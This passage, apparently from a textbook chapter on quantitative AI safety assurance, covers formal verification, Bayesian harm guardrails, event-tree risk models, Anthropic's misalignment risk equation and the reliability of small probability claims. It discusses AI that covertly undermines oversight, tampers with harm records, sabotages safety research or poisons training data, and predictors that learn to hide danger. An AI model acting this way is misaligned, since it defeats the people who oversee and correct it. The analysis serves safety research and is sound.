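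The real chance is probably far lower. The proof uses only the average and spread of the turbulence, so the limit must also cover air that is almost always calm but occasionally throws the drone a long way. The proof also depends on the world model being correct. If the standard deviation is really 0.3 metres, the limit rises to 5.4% and the drone fails, and rechecking the algebra would not reveal the mistake.

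Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. An ε of one in 10,000 per second adds about 0.6% over a minute. This raises the upper bound on the drone's risk to 1.2%, above the 1% that the specification allows. The value of ε does not come from a proof and is usually someone's credence.

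Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and a backup controller that takes over when the two don't match. Developers could make the proof easier by verifying a short period at a time, although the risks of successive periods still add up.

### Blocking an action on the worst plausible prediction

The drone's engineers had one world model, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how to limit risk when many models fit the data and nobody knows which is right. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is correct. A majority vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Acting on the highest prediction of harm is safe, because the correct member's prediction cannot be higher, but it lets one member with an implausible theory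 veto everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only members whose theories are plausible enough given the evidence.

The check happens at run time, before each action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, which might interrupt an essential service. Suppose the guardrail uses four theories about the patch. The posterior is the probability of each theory given the evidence.

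| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 5% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is about 1.5%. With a limit of 2%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the patch, even though the risk is 5% if theory C is true.

Bengio and colleagues count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every more probable theory. The parameter α sets the level of caution, and a smaller α means more caution. With α at 0.2, only A and B are plausible, the highest prediction is 0.2%, and the guardrail allows the patch. With α at 0.05, C is also plausible and the guardrail blocks the patch. With α at 0.005, D is included too, and the highest prediction rises to 90%.

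Their main bound is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i),$$

where I_α is the set of plausible theories. It holds for every action and at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The reason is that data rarely turn strongly against the theory that generated them. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level it remains in the set, and the highest prediction in the set cannot be lower than its own.

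This version allows observations to depend on each other and on the agent's earlier actions, but it requires the true theory to be on a countable list and have a prior above zero. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on that prior, which is hard to set when nobody knows which theory is true. If the prior might be as low as one in a million, 95% confidence requires an α below 5 in 100 million, so the guardrail must account for some theories that almost nobody believes.

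If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, and no two theories make identical predictions, a simpler rule works without α. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted chance of harm and uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. In the patch example, this is theory D, which predicts a 90% chance of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so the theory with the highest product must predict at least as high a chance of harm as the true theory does. But a developer cannot learn from this result how much data is enough. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

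### What happened in the experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a game in which exact calculation is possible. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either on or off, and a hidden pattern determines which of them add to the reward. The agent starts by considering all 1,024 possible patterns equally likely. If a reward exceeds a set level, the lever explodes and ends the game, which otherwise lasts up to 25 turns. The agent therefore seeks high rewards even though they can end the game, much as profit can conflict with safety.

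Over 10,000 games at each setting, an idealized guardrail with access to the true pattern almost eliminated explosions when the limit per action was low. With a limit of 10%, explosions were common. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The limit on single actions therefore needs to be far stricter than the limit on the whole deployment.

The cautious guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The theorem requires an α below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence in this game, which is probably well into the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

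In a separate run without blocking, the guardrail's estimates at larger values of α were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, the estimates at large α were usually too low. The overall rate was high because the estimates held for less dangerous actions. Reporting only that rate would have hidden the failures on the actions that most needed blocking.

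### Whether anyone can model the world and define harm

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that one formal verification proposal would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

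Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is weaker, because a model could be accurate enough to find one harmful plan that works without being accurate enough for a proof of safety, which has to cover every route to harm.

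Steve Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Omohundro then explained that he was focusing on protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. That goal is much more achievable than proving that a general AI agent will not harm anyone.

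People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead proving that a system is safe for every human behaviour within a broad range. This could work for a warehouse robot that must stop when a person is in front of it, whatever that person does. For a chatbot, the range would have to include people who follow any advice exactly, and very little useful advice could be proven safe for them.

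"Harm" is also difficult to specify, and measurable proxies for it tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that developers can combine several specifications, use AI to find cases where they disagree, and specify safe behaviour for a whole car even if they cannot specify correct behaviour for its vision system. The Bayesian approach treats different readings of "harm" as different theories and blocks an action if it is too dangerous under any plausible reading.

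The Bayesian approach also offers some protection against tampering with records of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when the system records it, and data cannot distinguish the two while the recording works. If α is small enough, both theories stay in the set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering is a harm under the first theory.

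Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They consider an imperfect definition good enough because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, not the goals the AI learns. The guardrail will still let through any harm that the definition leaves out.

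Even with a good definition, nobody can calculate exact posteriors over all theories of the world, so the proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate them. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, points out that such estimates can approach the exact answer with more computing power, so safety could improve as AI grows. But the theorem applies to exact posteriors. With finite computing power, the network may be wrong, and an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit its errors. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 paper relies on safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is high.

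Over-caution is also an open problem. Some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions, no matter how much data the agent receives. One suggestion is to have the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Blocking an action can be unsafe. For example, a self-driving car cannot just switch off its controller on a motorway, so it needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop.

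### Progress up to 2026

In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI now writes very long machine-checked proofs, which removes much of the labour that made formal verification expensive. But these proofs do not make the world model true. For example, someone still has to measure the wind even though a computer can check the drone's inequality instantly. Ammann also argues in *Safeguarded AI* that, as proofs get larger, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people still need to audit.

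Ammann directs a programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British research funder. Her predecessor, Dalrymple, cancelled its plan to train specialised AI because he expected general models to acquire most of the skills anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely, and the programme had turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

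Software is a sensible place to start because engineers can describe its partly digital environment far more exactly than a human body or an economy. Verified software components also withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, in an earlier American military programme. World models for more open settings are less advanced. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct", and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) remains a proposal for agents that would learn and check such models as they work.

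*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance that an AI agent's action breaks a security rule when the detectors enforcing the rule sometimes fail. The limit holds however the failures are correlated. If two filters each miss 1% of private data, and a leak requires both to miss it, the limit is 1%. It would be 0.01% if the filters failed independently, but they may fail on the same cases, as separately written flight programs tend to. The calculation needs correct failure rates for the filters, which someone has to measure by testing.

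The Bayesian guardrail has developed mainly on paper. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the plan of Bengio's non-profit organisation to train a "Scientist AI" that predicts harm without having goals of its own. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. A guardrail of this kind is useless if the predictor itself learns to hide danger, so in their 2026 paper Bengio and colleagues set a limit on the chance that training produces such a predictor:

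$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share, so the share after training is at most R times C. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000 (invented figures), the limit would be one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, and that C is small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove the limit but not that R and C are small, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

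The paper distinguishes between a limit on the extra risk of each answer and a limit on the residual risk of the whole deployment, which addresses the problem of accumulating risk in the lever game. However, it measures danger by the exact posterior given the training data, not by the true state of the world. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor may underestimate the hazard and allow the action.

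## Risk models that trace the steps from an AI system to a catastrophe

Analysts use risk models to estimate the probability of catastrophes that have never happened and can't be run as experiments, such as a pandemic that terrorists start with an AI system's help. Testing and proof don't help much with these, because testing requires failures that can be observed or sampled, and proof requires a system that can be described mathematically. To build a risk model, analysts list the ways an AI system could lead to the catastrophe, split each into steps, and estimate each step's probability from whatever data, tests and expert judgement they have. They then multiply the probabilities along each route and add the results.

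If scenario s begins f_s times a year, passes through steps with probabilities p_s1, p_s2 and so on, and does harm h_s, the expected harm per year is

$$E[\text{harm}] = \sum_s f_s \times p_{s1} \times p_{s2} \times \cdots \times h_s.$$

Each p is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. Much of the trouble with risk models comes from forgetting this condition.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that scenarios and probabilities are useful only together, because estimating probabilities without scenarios leaves gaps that nobody notices, and people need the probabilities to weigh a risk against a cost. They find that most published work on AI treats the two separately.

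### Event trees and where their numbers come from

Engineers call the general approach probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), it gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core.

One of its basic tools is the event tree, which starts from a single event and branches wherever something could stop it. Suppose criminals attack a hospital network 40 times a year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting in. The defenders then have a 75% chance of noticing before the attackers do serious damage. If they miss the attack, the backups have an 80% chance of working. With invented losses to go with these invented probabilities, the tree has four endings:

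| How one attempt ends | Probability | Loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers fail to get in | 90% | €0 | €0 |
| They get in, but the defenders notice | 7.5% | €200,000 | €15,000 |
| Nobody notices, but the backups work | 2% | €2 million | €40,000 |
| Nobody notices and the backups fail | 0.5% | €50 million | €250,000 |

The expected loss is €305,000 per attempt, or €12.2 million a year. The worst outcome accounts for 82% of this loss, although it happens only about once in five years.

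Now suppose an AI agent lets the criminals make 60 attempts a year and get in 15% of the time. The expected loss rises to about €27.5 million. The extra €15 million or so is the agent's marginal risk, measured against a world without it.

The 15% is the hardest number to estimate. Testers can measure how often the agent breaks into a practice network, but a hospital's network is different, and the criminals may use the agent badly or prefer another target. Touzet and colleagues complain that most public estimates of AI risk stop at the test score. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, and say that how to convert laboratory results into estimates of real-world risk still needs research.

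A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts from the outage and asks what must have gone wrong to cause it, then repeats the question for each cause. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two failures if the harm needs both, or adds them and subtracts the overlap if either would be enough. Working backwards can turn up causes that nobody would have thought of as a starting point.

### What changes when the system is an AI

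These tools suit machines made of distinct parts. An engineer assessing a power grid can draw the generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network cannot be divided into parts in this way. It also changes with each new release or round of fine-tuning, and it may fail in a way that is missing from the diagram. They compare assessing a neural network to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

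In the adapted method, assessors look for scenarios by examining aspects of the AI system rather than picking from a list of well-known dangers. These aspects include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what it can act on, such as tools or accounts). Assessors ask what hazards each aspect could create, then trace causal paths between the aspects and harm to society, working in both directions. For a system that might expose private data, this analysis suggests possible routes of attack, and tests show which ones work. Assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

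Wisakanto and colleagues also think it is a mistake to look for exact probabilities when there is no history to calculate them from. They ask for broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as one for each factor of ten. Giving a band is more honest than giving a single figure, but bands widen quickly when multiplied. Three steps that each have a 1% to 10% chance give a combined probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator with a limit of one in 100,000 could not tell from that range whether the system passes.

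### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can greatly understate the risk when one cause affects several steps. For example, a group might have to design a weapon and then produce it. If one group in ten consists of experts with a 50% chance at each step, and the others have a 1% chance at each, the average chance of success at each step is 5.9%. Multiplying 5.9% by itself suggests that 1 group in 290 would end up with the weapon. The correct figure is 1 in 40, because the groups that complete the design are mostly experts, who also have a 50% chance of producing the weapon.

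An analyst can keep track of this with a Bayesian network, which has a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one directly influences another. Here, arrows run from "expertise" to both "design" and "production". Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. If an intelligence agency learns that a group has finished its design, the chance that the group is expert rises from 10% to 85%, and its chance of succeeding at production rises from 5.9% to 43%. An event tree with averaged probabilities would have left the chance of successful production at 5.9%.

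Modelling dependence between steps requires more probabilities. A step with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32, and for catastrophic AI risks people would have to estimate most of them by judgement. This may partly explain why published attempts to quantify AI risk tend, as Touzet and colleagues observe, to neglect such dependence.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Structured expert elicitation is meant to make such judgements more systematic. The organisers define each question precisely enough that a later observer could tell whether the event had happened. Experts answer in private, usually giving a range as well as a best guess. They then see one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. Some organisers also ask test questions with known answers. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time is well calibrated, and the organisers may give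 that expert's other answers more weight.

The method used to combine experts' estimates can greatly change the result. If three experts put the probability of a step at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.7%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 1%. The ordinary average is right for calculating expected harm if each expert is equally likely to be correct, but in this example about 90% of it comes from the highest estimate.

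Calibrated answers are hard to get even when respondents know the subject first-hand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its staff on internal use of its models for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cited its own research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended different framing, a larger sample and finer answer options. Anthropic's staff could at least watch the models at work, whereas an expert asked about a terrorist group's chance of finishing a new pathogen has probably never seen a comparable case. Doing well on test questions about other matters is weak evidence that the expert is right about this one.

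### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* applies the same kind of arithmetic to harm from a model's own misalignment. It defines an individual computation as misaligned if it could affect the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The risk is the catastrophic harm expected from all such computations after mitigation.

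Anthropic sorts misalignment into kinds by whether people know about it and how widely it appears. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it ought to show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For the pathways to harm that Anthropic considers, the risk is then

$$R = \sum_k P_k \times H_k \times U_k,$$

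where P_k is the probability that a model has misalignment of kind k, H_k is the expected harm if it does, and U_k is the fraction of that harm that mitigation fails to prevent. If, to invent some figures, there were a 2% chance of a kind that would be expected to kill 10,000 people, and mitigation would prevent 95% of the deaths, it would contribute 10 expected deaths.

Anthropic argues for the size of each term in words:

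| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if present | Fraction not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

Two further claims address what the sum leaves out: that Anthropic's list of pathways is sufficient, and that the risk from people deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

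The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the equation an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition, and doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The identity holds only if U_k gives more weight to larger harms. For example, one kind of misalignment might take ten equally likely forms. Nine would do 1 unit of harm each, but mitigation stops them completely. The tenth would do 1,000 units, and nothing stops it. The average harm is 100.9 units and mitigation fails in 10% of cases. Multiplying these gives a remaining risk of about 10 units, but the true figure is 100. An assessor can make this mistake even with the right formula by counting how many kinds of misbehaviour the safeguards catch without considering which ones they miss.

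P_k and U_k also share a cause. Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine human oversight. A model with such capabilities would be more likely both to hide severe misalignment from testers and to get past the safeguards, so P_k and U_k would rise together, like the two steps of the weapon project. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

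Ratings in words make the argument readable, but "very low" times "somewhat low" has no definite value. An outsider therefore cannot check the multiplication or say how wrong one claim would have to be to change the answer. Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, which are not a term in the equation.

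### An estimate for novel biological weapons

The biological part of the August report does give numbers for a chain of events that Anthropic's February report had described without any. In that chain, a well-resourced programme tries to design a weapon more dangerous than any before it and succeeds, and someone then releases it on purpose or by accident. Anthropic thought each step plausible but the whole chain highly unlikely.

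Mowshowitz relays the probabilities that Anthropic has since attached to the steps:

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for any of ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

He says Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, as the high end and mentions estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. He asks how many actors the company has in mind. Ten is a reasonable guess because it would reproduce both ends of the range, but it is an inference from the arithmetic.

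The high end is 400 times the low end. To calculate an expected harm, an analyst needs an average, and the average depends on how likely the values inside each range are. One common choice for quantities that are uncertain by a factor of ten is the log-uniform distribution, which makes a value between 1% and 2% as likely as one between 5% and 10%. Its mean between a and b is

$$\frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

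This gives 3.9% for an attempt, 3.9% for success and 10.8% for use. If the three inputs are independent, the mean risk from ten actors is about 0.17% per decade, or 1 in 600.

They may well not be independent. Whatever makes one of Anthropic's guesses too low, such as a general underestimate of how determined these programmes are, could make the others too low as well. If all three inputs move together perfectly, the mean becomes

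$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} \times \frac{400-1}{\ln 400} \approx 0.33\%.$$

So correlation doubles the mean. It has a much larger effect on the probability that the risk exceeds 1% per decade, which rises from about 0.8% with independent inputs to about 12% with fully correlated ones.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution. Treating every value in each range as equally likely, and keeping the inputs independent, gives a mean of 0.38%. The evidence does not show which of these treatments is correct, and three defensible calculations from the same ranges give results that differ by more than a factor of two.

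Even the lowest of the three means, 0.17% per decade, would imply large expected damage. Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars a year in expected damage. The lowest mean is about a sixtieth of that annual risk, so the expected damage would still be at least a few billion dollars a year. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would raise the figure to tens of billions.

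### What the biological numbers leave open

Mowshowitz does not say whether the figures assume that the attackers have help from AI, and he asks whether the chance of success should depend on that help. Without an answer, nobody can use the figures to judge a particular model. If they describe a world without AI, they are a baseline, and the model's risk is whatever it adds. Finding the model's contribution from figures that already include AI requires subtracting that baseline.

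In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give meaningful help to already well-resourced programmes, so the two readings would have been close together for that model. The tests behind this judgement gave mixed results. On questions about the creative engineering of harmless biological agents, the model scored 0.603, against 0.14 for people with PhDs. In a trial where PhD-level experts had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, the results averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic requires to rule out serious danger.

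No formula converts a score of 0.603 into a change in the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds. Anthropic concedes that this threat is inherently difficult to connect to capability tests. Experts therefore still use judgement to estimate the part of the risk model that should be based on evidence about AI.

AI could also affect more than one step. If it doubled the chance of success and nothing else changed, the total risk would double. But Mowshowitz expects large states to try much more often if they think they can succeed. If attempts doubled as well, the risk would quadruple.

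He also thinks the starting figures are too low, especially for accidental release, given the historical record. One implication of Anthropic's own account supports him. In February the company cited credible evidence that secret weapons programmes are already operating. If just one of them is making an attempt of this kind, its chance of an attempt is 100%, and that programme alone carries a risk of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. The top of that range equals the top of the range for all ten actors. Existing programmes may be working on older weapons, which would not count as an attempt. Intelligence agencies might be able to find out, and the answer would matter more than further debate about whether 1% or 10% is the better guess.

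### Missing routes and false precision

A risk model adds up only the scenarios it lists, so even with perfect probabilities for all of them, it understates the total risk by whatever it omits. Anthropic's misalignment argument covers eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning of future models' training data and interference with decisions in major governments. It excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz objects to this exclusion on the grounds that recent failures at OpenAI, which led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did mostly incidental harm.

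He also argues, more generally, that a developer that names eight dangers and prepares for each has learned little about how it would cope with a ninth. To learn that, it would have to see how its defences perform against dangers it had not planned for. Wisakanto and colleagues sensibly recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, but the size of that buffer is another matter of judgement.

The number of steps an analyst divides a scenario into can also change the result. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give a total of about 1 in 1,000, but an expert who had put the whole scenario at 5% might still accept 50% for every step. The mistake is usually in the later steps. A group that has overcome nine obstacles is probably skilled and well funded, so its chance of overcoming the tenth should be far above 50%. Mowshowitz is wary of any argument that a catastrophe is unlikely because it needs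 several unlikely events, and he adds that the biological chain has only three.

The 0.17% figure is a subjective probability based on three ranges of opinion, a guess at the number of actors, and a distribution chosen for convenience. Anyone who quotes it should also give the range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50.

Comparisons of risk are more reliable than estimates of total risk. A safeguard that halves an attempt's chance of success halves the risk from that route whatever the other numbers are, as long as attackers do not switch to another route or another developer's model. The ranges also show where research would help most. Estimating the chance of an attempt to within a factor of two would shrink the overall range from 400-fold to 80-fold, while doing the same for the chance of use would shrink it only to 200-fold.

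For the gravest harms, other industries do not rely on such estimates alone. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely failure seems. They want the same for advanced AI, but accept that today's models are too opaque to provide strong evidence that they meet such requirements.

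## How far a calculated bound can be trusted

Testing, proof and risk models can all produce very small probabilities, but each one holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is

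$$P(X) = P(A) \times P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A) \times P(X \mid \neg A),$$

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would still leave the total at about one in a million.

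### How often careful arguments fail

Publishers had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill a patient. These figures are only a loose guide to how often risk assessments are wrong, because many errors would not change an assessment's conclusion and some serious flaws are never discovered.

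A calculated bound can be wrong because of an error in the calculation, the model or the background theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his time did not include radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about.

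A bound on an AI system's failures can be wrong for the same reasons, such as a bug in the grading script or a scenario missing from the risk model.

Doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so correcting nearly any error that matters will raise it. For larger probabilities, the correction is minor and can go either way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Argument error is therefore a much bigger problem for a developer's claim of one in a billion than for an estimate like the 0.17% per decade for novel biological weapons.

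P(X | ¬A) is the hardest term to estimate, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know its value accurately. It may be low, because a faulty proof that something is safe does not make that thing dangerous. In the example above, lowering the term from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would reduce the total to two in a billion. To justify a low value, an assessor needs separate evidence about what would happen if the main argument failed.

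### Why a stricter claim may not help

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies the same reasoning to new airliners. Suppose that 90% of properly certified models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but the other 10% turn out much worse, at one in a hundred. Someone who boards a newly certified model, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of up to

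$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}.$$

That is one in a thousand, or 10,000 times the certified figure. The percentages are illustrative, and the result is an average over good and bad models, so it does not describe any particular aircraft. It does show which improvements would help:

| Change to the example | Limit on the risk per flight |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Claim tightened from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
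| Doubt reduced from 10% to 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Backup argument that even a bad model fails at most once in 10,000 flights | 1 in 100,000 |

Strigini observes that regulators like to see backup arguments, although these would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. The last row assumes that the backup argument is certain, so in practice the gain would be smaller.

Even with high confidence in a safety claim, the calculated bound can be much higher than the claimed risk. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini take 99% confidence in a claimed risk of one in a billion, with a worst case of 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The bound is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed risk. They want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much, so that the numbers in such formulas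 have some basis.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times and lost its crew twice, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the risk of such a loss at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. By the engineers' estimate, the expected number of losses was 1.35.

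Feynman blamed the way officials used past success. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. The erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the design did not allow for any erosion, so any erosion meant that something was happening that they did not understand. Their mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, and Feynman wrote that the worst mistake was believing its answer.

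Looking back over 30 years of Shuttle flights, NASA estimated that the first had about a 1 in 12 chance of killing the crew (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*). Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. Even with a constant risk of 1 in 12, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row would have been about 12%, so the earlier successes were weak evidence of safety. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights. It fell substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes.

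According to Benjamin and colleagues, the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given at the time. They found a similar gap for nuclear reactors. A major American study had predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, but the actual worldwide rate has been about one in 5,000, and was one in 2,000 in the early years, which is 4 to 10 times the prediction. They suggest adding a margin for risks that nobody has yet recognised.

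A multiplier of this size makes sense for systems whose estimated risk is already fairly high and whose engineers can learn from accidents what to fix. It would not have been enough to correct management's figure of 1 in 100,000, and it is not enough for a claim of one in a billion, where a single flaw can raise the risk by far more than a factor of ten. After a catastrophe that nobody survived, there would also be no chance to correct the estimate.

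### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it could create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also used astronomical evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, yet the Moon has survived and stars do not explode as often as they would if such collisions were dangerous.

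One group's main bound on the risk of catastrophe was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which the group called "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this by the world's population of six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000. In an earlier draft, that group had said that even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the statement after Kent's criticism, but by his account the earlier draft had already helped win government approval for the experiment.

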